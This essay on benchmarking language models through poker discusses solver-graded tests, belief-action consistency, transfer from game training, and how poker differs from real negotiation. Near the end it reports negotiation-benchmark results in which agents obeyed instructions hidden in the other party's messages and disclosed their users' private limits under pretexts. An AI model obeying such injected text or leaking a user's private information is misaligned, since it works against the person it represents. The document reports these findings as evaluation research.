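One could argue that the worst case is too pessimistic, because local best response had complete knowledge of the programs it beat, while real opponents have to learn from the hands they see. Slumbot's rivals in 2016 did not come close to winning 402 bb/100 from it. Professionals and enthusiasts used KataGo for about three years before anyone noticed its weakness.

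Trying to exploit an opponent is also risky, because a best response based on a wrong model of the opponent can itself be highly exploitable (*StratFormer*, 2026). The risk may be manageable, since the agent in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) learned to win more from flawed players in Kuhn and Leduc poker while staying close to break-even against an equilibrium player.

The reply is reasonable for an agent that plays a few hands against strangers. It is much weaker for a commercial language model, because anyone can practise against the same model in private for as long as they can pay. Foster notes that what an opponent learns from one copy may work against every other copy used in a similar way. In Go, finding the weakness took a large training run, but a person who had studied the games could then exploit it.

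It is therefore worth measuring how hard a weakness is to find, as well as how large it is. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both have the worst possible exploitability, but only the first is hard to beat. Tseng and colleagues' definition of robustness includes the computation needed to train a successful attacker. A tester of a poker agent could report how much an attacker wins after studying 100, 1,000 and 10,000 of the agent's hands.

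## Can an agent be judged by its decisions instead of its winnings?

A tester can grade an agent's decisions one at a time if each has a reliable answer. Solvers supply nearly exact answers for small games and rougher ones for no-limit hold'em. Grading decisions removes most of the luck and requires far fewer resources than a long match. But a tester with a faulty answer key can mark good play as wrong, which has happened in at least one published test.

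An agent that goes all-in with an 80% chance of winning still loses its stack one time in five. When that happens, its chip total falls even though the decision was good. A grader that judges the decision counts it as right whether the agent wins or loses. DIVAT, a forerunner of this approach, compares a player's betting with that of a straightforward player.

Grading decisions also yields more data from the same play than counting winnings does. The 1,000 hands in Singla and colleagues' experiment contained 9,115 actions but produced only 50 tournament results. The actions provide somewhat less information than 9,115 independent decisions would, because an agent that misjudges its hand on the flop will often misjudge it again on the turn.

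### Solved situations as exam questions

Zhuang and colleagues published *POKERBENCH* in 2025 as a quick substitute for long matches. It tests a model on 11,000 situations from six-player no-limit hold'em, 1,000 before the flop and 10,000 after it, and compares each answer with a solver's. One score measures how often the model picks the right kind of action, such as a call or a raise. A stricter score also requires the right bet size. With this many situations, the standard error of a score near 50% is about half a percentage point, so a gap of two points between models is unlikely to be luck.

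Folding is so often right in ordinary play that a model that always folded would agree with the solver almost 90% of the time. Zhuang and colleagues therefore balanced the questions so that folds, calls, checks, and bets or raises are each the correct answer to a quarter of them. They also kept only situations in which the solver chooses one action more than half the time, so that each question has a clear answer.

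The second rule misses some frequency mistakes. In the earlier bluffing game, an equilibrium bettor without the flush checks five times in six, so the correct answer for that hand would always be "check". A bettor who never bluffs would get a perfect score, even though an observant opponent could exploit them. The test would also leave out the opponent's decision, because the opponent should call exactly half the time.

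Zhuang and colleagues tested whether models with higher scores also win more. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on similar situations and saved it at three stages, then had each pair of versions play 50,000 hands.

| Match | Strict scores | Winner's margin (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version beat middle version | 78% and 66% | 24.8 |
| Latest version beat earliest version | 78% and 59% | 50.9 |
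| Middle version beat earliest version | 66% and 59% | 35.0 |

With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, the standard error is about 6 bb/100, so luck can't explain these results. But three stages of one training run are an easy test of the score, because more training on a solver's choices should improve both the score and the play. The experiment doesn't show that the score ranks different models correctly.

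The one match between different models went the other way. GPT-4 had a strict score of only 54%, yet it beat the latest version of Llama by 22 bb/100. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this partly to GPT-4's habit of betting into an opponent who had led the betting in the previous round. Solvers rarely do this, so Llama's training data contained few examples of it. But the result may be due to chance, because the match lasted only 1,000 hands and the standard error was about 41 bb/100. The test has a similar gap, since questions drawn from games between two sound players don't test how a model responds to a weak player's strange bets.

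### Does one score measure one skill?

Sattiraju, in *Evaluating LLMs as Poker Players*, put all 11,000 questions to seven models. GPT-5 mini chose the right kind of action 60% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 59% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 49%. The weakest model, Qwen2.5 7B, did so 27% of the time.

Sattiraju analysed the answers with item-response theory, a method from educational testing. Its basic formula is

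chance of a right answer = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If poker were a single skill, one ability per model would be enough to predict its answers. Sattiraju tested this by repeatedly hiding a fifth of the answers and predicting them from the rest.

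Extra abilities that the computer found by itself made the predictions worse. Sattiraju then grouped the questions in advance and gave each model a separate ability for each group. The last column of the table shows the results as the typical probability that each version gave to the hidden answers.

| Grouping of the questions | Groups | Typical probability of the hidden answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (one ability) | 1 | 41% |
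| Before or after the flop | 2 | 45% |
| Skill, as labelled by a language model | 8 | 55% |
| Correct action | 4 | 55% |
| Skill, as labelled by fixed rules | 8 | 56% |
| Correct action and skill | 11 | 58% |

Every grouping beat the single ability, but giving every answer a 50% chance would have beaten it too. This is probably because seven models provide too few answers to estimate the properties of each question. About half of the gain in fit remained when Sattiraju shuffled the language model's skill labels at random, so some of the improvement comes from having groups of any kind.

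The differences between groups may reflect habits more than skills. Qwen2.5 7B did better than any other model on questions where the right action was to call, and worse than any other on the rest, because it almost always called. Calling every time would have scored 25%. Reporting the score for each action separately reveals this kind of habit, which the overall score hides. The analysis is weaker evidence that poker skill divides into these eight parts, and Sattiraju doesn't claim that it does.

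### Nine scores for one player

Singla and colleagues grade models on poker hands the models have played instead of on set questions. Each model gets nine scores from 0 to 1, for bet sizing, bluffing, opponent reading, composure after bad luck, adaptability, prediction accuracy, mixing, factual accuracy and awareness of position. Most of the scores come from counting actions or checking factual claims in the model's reasoning. For bluffing and opponent reading, other language models also judge the reasoning.

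The models rank differently on the profile than on chips won. Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips but came fifth of seven on the average of the nine scores, with 0.58 (95% interval 0.49 to 0.66). Grok 4 was second in chips and had the highest average, 0.61 (0.53 to 0.70). Singla and colleagues conclude that ranking models by a single number systematically misjudges them. But the two intervals largely overlap, so the order of these two models on the profile could be due to chance.

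Several of the nine scores also have their own problems. Grok 4's bluffing score of 0.83, the highest of any model, is based on six bluffs, and 40% of the score depends on whether the opponents folded, which is partly luck. The mixing score is based on how often a model takes its most common action in a given seat and betting round, whatever its cards. A player who always raises the best 40% of hands and always folds the others never mixes, but would score 0.4, which is within the range that Singla and colleagues give for equilibrium play.

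Even Singla and colleagues' example of a factual error is mistaken. Kimi K2 held the queen and jack of hearts, and the board showed the four, two and six of hearts and the nine of diamonds. Kimi wrote that it had a queen-high flush and that only a flush with the ace or king of hearts would beat it. The researchers count the flush as a hallucination, but two hearts in the hand and three on the board make a flush. They also object that Kimi mentioned an ace and a king that weren't in its hand or on the board. Their factual-accuracy score penalises any such mention, so a model loses points for considering what the opponent might hold.

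In a separate experiment, Singla and colleagues tested whether notes from an earlier tournament help. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2 each played ten sessions of ten hands with the notes and ten without. In the main text, GPT-5.4 won 115 chips more per session with the notes, while Kimi K2 did 109 worse and Claude 43 worse. None of these differences is statistically significant, and the two conditions' labels are swapped in the appendix, which would reverse all three effects. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether memory helps or hurts any of the models.

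### Does the action fit the belief?

A good poker decision depends on what the opponent is likely to hold, so an agent can go wrong by misjudging the opponent's cards or by acting badly on a correct judgment. Kingston and colleagues grade these two steps separately. They tested Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral Nemo, open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, on five small games that a solver can solve almost exactly. The games were Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em, Goofspiel (in which players bid cards for prizes), Liar's Dice, and Dark Hex (a board game with hidden moves).

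Each model faced four opponents in every game: a simple program that always bets, a program trained by self-play, the equilibrium strategy, and a program designed to calculate a best response from its beliefs. Each model played 10,000 hands against each opponent. The three models made almost 1.2 million decisions in total, and Kingston and colleagues scored them on eight properties.

| Property | Question |
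|---|---|
| Invariance | Does the model play the same way if only the names of the actions change? |
| Adaptivity | Does it do better against an opponent as the hands go by? |
| Randomisation | Do its actions give up less value than random ones? |
| Payoff sensitivity | Does it play the same way if all payoffs change scale? |
| Calibration | Are its stated probabilities more accurate than an even guess? |
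| Sequential rationality | Does it stay close to the solver in situations that sound play almost never reaches? |
| Belief and action | Is its stated belief accurate, and does its action fit that belief? |
| Value of information | Does it seek out information that is worth the cost? |

The reference for the model's belief is the equilibrium posterior, the probability of each hidden card if the opponent plays the equilibrium strategy. Suppose a model playing Kuhn poker holds the 2 and passes, and the opponent bets. The opponent has either the 1 or the 3, which were equally likely at the start. An equilibrium opponent always bets with the 3 but bets with the 1 only a third of the time, so the probability of a 3 is 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4.

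Kingston and colleagues ask the model for its own probabilities in a separate request that doesn't mention the action the model chose. They add up the absolute differences from the equilibrium posterior and halve the total, so 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means none. A model that still considers the two cards equally likely is off by (1/4 + 1/4)/2 = 1/4.

The action has a different reference, which is the best response to the belief the model stated, even if that belief is wrong. In the example, calling costs one chip and wins three if the opponent has the 1. If *p* is the stated probability of the 1, calling gains on average

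3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1

chips more than folding. A model that states 1/2 should call, because calling gains one chip. If it folds, its action doesn't fit its belief. A model that states the correct 1/4 can do either, because the gain is zero.

A random action agrees with the stated belief half the time in Kuhn poker and 12% of the time in Liar's Dice, which has more actions to choose from. The table shows results at temperature zero, without memory of earlier hands.

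| Model | Distance of belief from equilibrium posterior | Share of actions that fit the stated belief | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.250 | 0.528 | 0.376 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.288 | 0.431 | 0.375 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.283 | 0.390 | 0.361 |

All three models did worse than a player who stated the initial probabilities and never updated them, who would be off by only 0.17 to 0.18. The comparison favors that player partly because many decisions come at the start of a hand, when there is nothing to update on and the initial probabilities are correct. At later decisions, the models were off by about 0.42 and the player who never updates by 0.42 to 0.49, so the models' stated beliefs were about as inaccurate as if they had ignored what the opponent did.

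### The same action whatever the cards

If a model always takes the same action, that action can fit a belief only by coincidence. Kingston and colleagues therefore checked whether each model's choice varied between situations with the same legal actions. They left out combinations of model, game and opponent in which the model saw too little variety or the solver's preferred action never changed. Of the remaining 38 combinations, the model's action never varied in 10, varied wherever it could in 8, and varied only in some places in 20. OLMo 2, for example, ignored its card when playing Kuhn poker.

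In combinations where the model mostly responded to the situation, Qwen2.5's actions fitted its beliefs 19 percentage points more often than chance. The margin was 17 points for Mistral Nemo, based on only four combinations. OLMo 2's actions fitted its beliefs 4 points less often than chance.

Whether a model always took the same action depended on the temperature and the wording of the prompt. Counting cases where the solver's action was also constant, 16 of 46 combinations showed no variation at temperature zero, compared with 5 of 50 at temperature 0.2. Some of the added variation may be random noise rather than a response to the cards. With an earlier version of the prompt, Mistral Nemo was the model that always took the same action in Kuhn poker, and OLMo 2 mostly responded to its card. The results on beliefs hardly changed with temperature.

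Small changes to the prompt can affect individual decisions too. When Kingston and colleagues reversed the order of the legal actions in the prompt, 19% to 27% of the models' decisions changed.

They also found that one of their scores, for adaptivity, doesn't work. They ran a program that learns its opponent's habits, and the program's winnings against the always-betting opponent in Kuhn poker rose from 0.14 chips a hand in the first hundred hands to 0.34 afterwards. The adaptivity score barely reflected this improvement because it compares the first thousand hands with the second thousand, and the program had learned what it needed early in the first thousand. Running a player with a known ability through a new test is an easy way to find such faults.

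### Knowing and doing

The knowing–doing gap that Lin and colleagues identified is a similar mismatch, between models' actions and their written reasoning. In an example from *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Qwen2.5 3B held a ten and a three and correctly reasoned that the hand was weak and folding was best, but then raised.

To measure the gap, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rate how well five models' actions matched their reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 2. The averages ranged from 1.53 for Qwen2.5 3B to 1.88 for o4-mini, so most actions followed from the reasoning. Factual errors were a much bigger problem for the smallest model, which scored only 0.18 for factual accuracy in Leduc hold'em. The ratings are rough because they are based on 20 samples of reasoning per model and GPT-4.1 mini was also one of the five models rated.

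The agreement looks much higher than in Kingston and colleagues' experiment, but the two tests measure different things. Written reasoning normally leads up to a particular action, so the action will usually match it. Kingston and colleagues' test is harder to pass because they ask for probabilities separately and calculate which action those probabilities justify. They also point out a possible flaw in their test. They told the model to assume an unexploitable opponent when they asked for a belief, but didn't describe the opponent when they asked for an action. A model that made different assumptions in the two cases could fail the test without being inconsistent.

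A model's stated belief may also differ from the information it uses. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple statistical tools, called probes, to read hidden facts such as the opponent's card from the internal activity of three open models. The probes were more accurate than the models' stated beliefs in four of five comparisons. In simple repeated games with two actions, the best response to the belief the probe decoded would have earned more than the model's own play about 95% of the time.

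This suggests that the models have useful information that they neither report nor fully act on. Sobotka and colleagues also altered a model's internal activity to push it towards a different belief. In the repeated games, this moved its choices in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The belief therefore influences the action, but only weakly. A tester who reads only a model's explanations could easily misjudge what it has worked out and why it acted.

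### When the answer key is wrong

Many games have several equilibria, but a solver normally finds only one. In Kuhn poker, one optimal strategy for the first player always bets the 3, while another always passes with it. If the solver finds the first, a player who follows the second gets the worst possible score for that decision, even though both strategies are optimal.

Kingston and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also measured how much value each action lost. In 80% of decisions in Kuhn poker and 87% in Leduc hold'em, the model chose an action worth within 0.01 chips of the best one. The models look worse when judged by their distance from the solver's strategy. Measuring lost value also separates small mistakes from large ones, which a right-or-wrong score treats alike. Sattiraju suggests grading *POKERBENCH* by lost value, but the published data don't include the value of each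 action.

A departure from equilibrium can also be the best play against a weak opponent. Against the opponent who always bets, the bet in the Kuhn example reveals nothing, so the 1 and the 3 are still equally likely. A model that recognises this and states 1/2 is right, but Kingston and colleagues' score puts it 1/4 away from the reference. The score would therefore penalise an agent that learned to exploit this opponent. A tester who knows the opponent's strategy can instead calculate the true probabilities and the true best response, but the score then applies only to that opponent.

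Full no-limit hold'em has no exact solution to grade decisions against. *POKERBENCH* relies on approximate solutions, leaves out hands with more than two raises before the flop, and covers a six-player game, where an equilibrium strategy can still lose. These approximations matter little when a model makes a clear mistake, such as folding a pair of aces before the flop, but they can decide the grade when two actions are almost equally good. A tester can reduce the problem by counting only mistakes whose expected loss is clearly larger than the solver's margin of error.

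## Does skill at poker carry over to other tasks?

Skill at poker could carry over in two ways. Models that play well might also do well at other tasks, in which case a poker score would help predict their performance. Or practising poker might make a model better at those tasks. One can be true without the other. For example, good chess players are often good at mathematics, but that doesn't mean chess lessons would improve a child's marks.

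Language models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on most others, but no one appears to have published a correlation between poker results and a general measure of capability. Training small models on simple games, including Kuhn poker, has improved their scores in mathematics and science. Scores rose by eight to ten percentage points for models that had previously learned only to predict text, and by one or two points for models that had already received further training.

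### Good models are good at most things

Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields. Because the rankings are similar, Epoch AI combines the benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now uses 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models.

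A poker score would therefore probably correlate with the index whether or not it measured anything special. Epoch AI warns that correlations look higher when the models span many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. The GTO Wizard Benchmark covers such a span, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.4. A high correlation across that range wouldn't help anyone choose between the top five models, whose poker scores are too close to rank.

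The index includes some games, such as chess puzzles, the board game Earthborne Rangers and BALROG, a collection of video games. These games correlate with the index partly because their scores are used to calculate it. Poker scores aren't part of the index, so they wouldn't correlate with it for this reason.

A correlation based on few models is also imprecise. If a tester finds a correlation of 0.7 between poker scores and the index across 15 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.9. With five models, the fewest that Epoch AI accepts for a pair of benchmarks, it runs from about −0.5 to almost 1. Playing more hands makes each poker score more precise but does not make up for having few models.

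### Slay the Spire

Epoch AI has also tested models on Slay the Spire, a single-player video game in which the player builds a deck of cards to fight monsters. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that leading models could barely beat the game a few months earlier and now win more than 90% of runs at the easiest setting. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), GPT-6 Astra won 98% of runs at the base difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, it won 17% and GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, while the other models won almost none.

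These two models score 169 and 168 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at or just below the top. That fits the idea that skill at the game increases with general ability, but Mantell and Stewart don't report a correlation, and two models can't establish one. The difficulty setting would also affect the answer, because if most models win almost every run or almost none, their scores can't reflect the differences in their general ability. Poker win rates against a strong fixed opponent can vary more.

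Slay the Spire is nearly ten years old, so models may have learned a lot about it from the internet. To check, the researchers also tested them on the sequel, which came out in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting. That setting is easier than the original's (top human players win about 95% of runs, compared with 85% in the original), but the result still suggests that the models' skill didn't come only from what they had read about the older game.

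### What a poker score could add

Even a strong correlation wouldn't make a poker score worth collecting. Suppose that a company wants to predict how well models negotiate. If the general index predicts this just as well, an expensive poker match adds nothing. A partial correlation estimates how closely poker and negotiation scores agree among models of equal general ability:

(*a* − *bc*)/√((1 − *b*²)(1 − *c*²)),

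where *a* is the correlation between poker and negotiation, *b* is the correlation between poker and the index, and *c* is the correlation between negotiation and the index.

In an invented example, poker and negotiation scores have a correlation of 0.7 with each other (*a*), and each has a correlation of 0.8 with the index (*b* and *c*). The partial correlation between poker and negotiation scores, controlling for the index, is only (0.7 − 0.64)/0.36 = 0.17. The index alone explains 64% of the variation in negotiation scores, and adding the poker score raises this to 65%.

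For Earthborne Rangers, Epoch AI plots each model's score beside the score predicted from the index. A model that scores well above its prediction may have an ability the index doesn't measure, but it may also have been lucky or had relevant practice.

One such ability could be learning from experience. Epoch AI argues that learning an unfamiliar game is a reasonable proxy for learning a new job or understanding a new scientific idea, because the core activity is similar. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers. A set of unrelated questions would not reveal this kind of improvement.

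A long poker match could also measure learning, if the harness let the model keep notes and the tester checked whether its luck-adjusted win rate rose. But Epoch AI recommends fairly obscure games, which models are unlikely to know from training, and poker is one of the best-documented games. The claim that learning a game predicts learning a job also rests on the similarity between the two. Testing it would require measuring both in the same models.

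### Training on games

*SPIRAL* is the main experiment on whether practising games such as poker makes a model better at other tasks. It trained language models by having them play tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game against copies of themselves. The only reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Training lasted 400 steps of 128 samples each. The models then took eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, without having trained on any related problems.

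The seats in these games aren't equal. The first player in Kuhn poker loses slightly on average even with perfect play, so a loss from that seat isn't necessarily a sign of bad decisions. *SPIRAL* corrects for this by keeping a running average for each game and seat:

adjusted result = result − average for that game and seat.

Without the correction, training became unstable. The model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only a move, and its benchmark average fell from 44% to 40%.

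The table gives the average score on the eight benchmarks. For comparison, the researchers also trained each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

| Model | Before training (%) | After imitation (%) | After self-play (%) | Gain from self-play (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
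| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 | 1.4 |

Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4%, a gain of 9.4 points out of the 10.5. This is the best evidence that practising a form of poker can improve a model at something else.

The choice of opponent mattered too. Training against an opponent that moved at random failed. Training against a fixed model, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, helped at first, but the gains then levelled off. The trained model's win rate against Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its benchmark scores improved less than with self-play, in which the opponent kept getting better.

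The first three models in the table are base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little training in following instructions. The other two had more training before the experiment and gained far less. A gain of 1.4 points could easily be noise, since two of the eight benchmarks are mathematics competitions with only 30 problems each. The models at the top of poker leaderboards have had much more training than any of these five, so the smaller gains better indicate how much poker practice would help them.

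### Was it the poker?

A base model may be able to solve a problem but fail to reason step by step or give its answer in the required form. Almost any training that rewards valid answers could then raise its scores. The untrained model in *SPIRAL* may have had this problem. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, it won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games and 21.5% of its Kuhn poker games, while a player choosing moves at random won 24.5% and 31.3%. Because the model did worse than chance at tic-tac-toe, it may have lost some games through invalid moves.

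*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) gives a reason for caution. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on mathematics problems with random rewards, and its score on a standard mathematics test still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 when correct answers were rewarded. *SPIRAL* partly answers this objection, because training against the random opponent didn't help and a model from the Llama family, Octothinker, also gained eight points. But its main results don't include a model given the same amount of training on an ordinary task with no opponent. *SPIRAL* also cites an earlier project, ViGaL, in which practice at single-player visual games improved mathematical reasoning, so a game may not need an opponent to have this effect.

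If hidden information were what mattered, a model trained on Kuhn poker should do better at other games with hidden information than one trained on tic-tac-toe, where both players see everything. The table shows win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash in two training games and in Truth and Deception, which none of the models had practised.

| Model | Kuhn poker | Simple negotiation | Truth and Deception |
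|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 21.5% | 15.6% | 49.6% |
| Trained on tic-tac-toe | 24.4% | 30.5% | 79.9% |
| Trained on Kuhn poker | 48.5% | 28.7% | 81.6% |
| Trained on negotiation | 16.8% | 39.1% | 82.8% |
| Standard instruction-tuned model | 48.5% | 46.2% | 75.5% |

Training on tic-tac-toe helped nearly as much as training on poker in Truth and Deception, and slightly more in negotiation. Most of the improvement in games the models hadn't practised therefore seems to come from something the training runs had in common. *SPIRAL* instead concludes that each game develops its own skills, and cites results from Pig Dice, a game of deciding when to stop rolling. When the three specialists played each other, the poker-trained model won 91.7% of its games and the negotiation-trained model won 1.1%. But the difference largely disappeared against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which all three models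 beat in at least 97% of their Pig Dice games.

The table also shows that the poker-trained model and the instruction-tuned model were equally good at Kuhn poker, but the instruction-tuned model was far better at negotiation. As Chollet's argument implies, a poker score is a worse predictor of a model's other abilities if its developer trained it on poker.

The researchers also looked for habits that might have carried over, using GPT-4.1 to classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values, the habit most typical of poker, in 78% of games and 28% of solutions. The model used the same methods in both, but this does not show that it carried them over from the games. Working through cases is a common way to solve mathematics problems, and expected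 values are no use in most of those problems.

### Footballers and poker players in the laboratory

Economists have studied a similar question in people. In a penalty kick, both the kicker and the goalkeeper have to be unpredictable. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008), in *Experientia docet*, tested whether professional footballers keep this skill in an unfamiliar setting. They had professionals and college students play a laboratory game with the same structure as a penalty kick.

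In this game, the kicker and the goalkeeper each choose one of two sides. If they choose the same side, the kicker scores 60% of the time on the first side and 70% on the second. If they choose different sides, the kicker scores 95% of the time when kicking to the first side and 90% when kicking to the second. At equilibrium, the kicker chooses the first side 36% of the time and the goalkeeper chooses it 45% of the time.

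The players also tried a game that none of them had seen before, designed by the economist Barry O'Neill. Each player secretly chooses a joker or one of three numbered cards. One player wins if both choose the joker or if they choose two different numbers, and the other wins otherwise. In equilibrium, each player chooses the joker 40% of the time and each number 20% of the time.

Palacios-Huerta and Volij found that the footballers played very close to equilibrium in both games and that their choices didn't depend on their previous choices. The students played far from equilibrium. This looked like strong evidence that skill at mixing carries over from the football pitch to an abstract game.

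In *Does Experience Teach?*, Wooders (2010) reanalysed the data and disagreed. If a player chooses at random, his choices in the first half of the session don't help predict those in the second. But professional footballers who had chosen an action unusually often in the first half tended to choose it less in the second. An opponent who noticed this pattern could predict their choices, even if their totals matched equilibrium play. The footballers also differed from one another in how often they chose each action, in a way that didn't fit equilibrium. On all the measures Wooders checked, the students came closer to equilibrium than the footballers.

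Levitt, List and Reiley's *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field* (2010) reports new experiments using the same kinds of game with college students, professional bridge players, world-class poker players and American professional footballers. None of the groups generally played close to equilibrium. The researchers also had professionals play against preprogrammed computers and questioned them afterwards. They concluded that the professionals most likely couldn't transfer their skill at randomising to the unfamiliar setting.

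Another possible explanation for the poker players' results is that poker had not taught them to choose at random. The deal supplies much of the randomness in poker, so a player who always raises with certain hands and folds the rest can be hard to read without ever making a random choice. O'Neill's game has no random deal, so players have to supply the randomness themselves.

Professionals don't always mix their choices well, even in their own sports. Kovash and Levitt (2009), in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, analysed more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 plays in American football. Pitchers appeared to throw too many fastballs, football teams passed too rarely, and both switched between options more often than they would have by choosing at random. Kovash and Levitt roughly estimated that correcting these mistakes could win a baseball team up to two more games a season.

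Experience seems to help more when the new task resembles the old one. *Blind Stealing* (Van Essen and Wooders, 2013) compared experienced online poker players with novices in a simplified version of Texas hold'em. From the start, the experienced players bet and called at rates closer to equilibrium. Together with Levitt, List and Reiley's results, this suggests that poker skill carries over to a simplified poker game but not reliably to a game that shares only poker's mathematics.

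### Chess lessons

When skill at one task improves performance on a very different one, psychologists call it "far transfer". They have studied it more thoroughly in chess than in poker, because many schools teach chess in the hope of improving mathematics. *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined 24 studies, covering 2,788 children who had chess lessons and 2,433 who didn't. On average, the chess group scored about a third of a standard deviation higher, and the advantage was larger in mathematics than in reading.

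Sala and Gobet also found that none of these studies had an ideal design, which would include comparing chess both with another new activity and with no activity. Children may do better simply because a new class is exciting or gives them extra attention. In a later review, they found that the benefit was smaller in better experiments.

They then ran two experiments. In the larger one, with 233 children, one group had 25 hours of chess lessons, another played draughts and a third did neither. Afterwards, the three groups did not differ significantly in mathematical problem-solving. *SPIRAL* needs the same kind of comparison group, a model trained for just as long on something other than strategy games.

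### What trading firms believe

*Sequoia, OpenAI, and Citadel Host Pokerbot Tournament at Harvard* (Sreedhar, 2026) reports that trading firms have long used poker in recruiting because they value the ability to estimate probabilities and make decisions with limited information. Jane Street, Citadel and Hudson River Trading sponsor Harvard's student poker club.

Trading firms' interest in poker players shows what employers believe, and they may be right to look for players even if poker teaches nothing useful for trading. Numerate people who like risk and competition may be drawn to both, and sponsoring a poker club is a cheap way to meet such students. To show that poker skill predicts success at work, a firm would have to compare its hires' poker results with their later performance. Showing that poker improves traders would require an experiment in which the firm randomly assigned new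 staff to learn either poker or something else.

The tournament that Sreedhar describes tested skill at directing AI tools more than skill at poker. Students had 60 minutes to build a bot for a version of poker they had never seen, and the bots then played 10,000 games against one another. Abhishek Malani, the Sequoia partner who proposed the event, said it wasn't for recruiting and was meant to reward creativity now that AI can write most code. One competitor, Juliana Li, said AI tools made it possible to do quite well without knowing how to play poker.

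### Why models may differ from people

The human studies give reason to doubt that poker skill carries over widely to other tasks, but they may not apply to language models. Much of a human expert's skill is quick recognition of familiar positions, which is useless where those positions don't occur. Models usually write out their reasoning in both poker and mathematics, so a habit of listing the possible cases could help in both without being adapted. A model can also practise far more. One *SPIRAL* run used about 51,000 samples of play, while the children in Sala and Gobet's experiment had 25 hours of lessons.

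In people, the same general abilities help with cards, school and work, so a test of one helps predict performance in the others. But training a model on solver data can raise its poker score without improving its other abilities, and can even make them worse. DeepSeek's model lost two points on the benchmarks after it learned to imitate expert games.

The experiment is easier to run with models than with children, because no one can see how a child who learned chess would have done without it. A developer can train one copy of a model on poker and another on an equally demanding task without hidden information, then give both the same negotiation test. Repeating this with several models, including ones that already reason well, would show whether poker practice improves negotiation more than the other training does.

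## What do real strategic settings contain that poker leaves out?

Poker is easy to score because it has fixed rules, known payoffs, strictly opposed interests and few legal actions. Hands are short, so a tester can deal hundreds of thousands of them. Negotiations, international crises and financial markets lack most of these features. Researchers have built tests closer to these settings, but they usually yield fewer independent results, and good play is harder to define.

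### What the tester loses

Real negotiators can bring in another party partway through a negotiation or change what it is worth, while poker players can't do either during a hand. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026), which draws on interviews with frontline negotiators and studies of climate conferences, finds that agreements usually come from repeated talks in pairs and small groups, and rarely from a single round of bargaining. Choosing whom to approach first is therefore part of the strategy.

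Payoffs are also less clear than in poker. A poker chip has the same value for everyone, but an agent that bargains for a user has to respect what that user wants, including what to keep private. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests this in 1,435 scenarios. The best of 17 language models represented its user faithfully in 75% of them, and the weakest in 6%. A simple rule-based agent with the same information did so in 92%. Models that reached more deals were generally more faithful, but a deal alone doesn't show that the agent served its user.

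A poker player can only fold, check, call or choose a bet size, whereas a negotiator can write anything. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) notes that keeping binding offers separate from free text makes it much easier to calculate what an agent has gained. But free text gives the other side a way to attack. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, models obeyed an instruction hidden in the other party's message in 5% to 57% of the cases where they received one. When the other party used a pretext to ask for a private fact or the user's limit, the models revealed it in 2% to 56% of cases. A poker harness passes on only legal actions, so an agent with these weaknesses would not lose chips because of them.

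Finally, a company may negotiate a particular merger only once, and it may take years to learn whether the price was right. Nobody can replay the talks with the sides swapped. Even in a simulation that produces only wins and losses, the win rate over 20 games between equal players has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

### When both sides can gain

Suppose a machine is worth $100 to a buyer and $60 to its owner. Each has to spend $5 preparing for talks without knowing whether the other will turn up. If both turn up, they agree on a price of $80, and each gains $20, or $15 after preparation costs. The table gives the buyer's result first.

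| | Owner negotiates | Owner stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer negotiates | $15, $15 | −$5, $0 |
| Buyer stays away | $0, −$5 | $0, $0 |

A buyer who wants the best guaranteed result should not negotiate, because negotiating can lose them $5. Maximising the guaranteed result is sound equilibrium play in heads-up poker, but if both sides do it here, each gives up $15. This can't happen in a zero-sum game, because there is no joint gain to miss.

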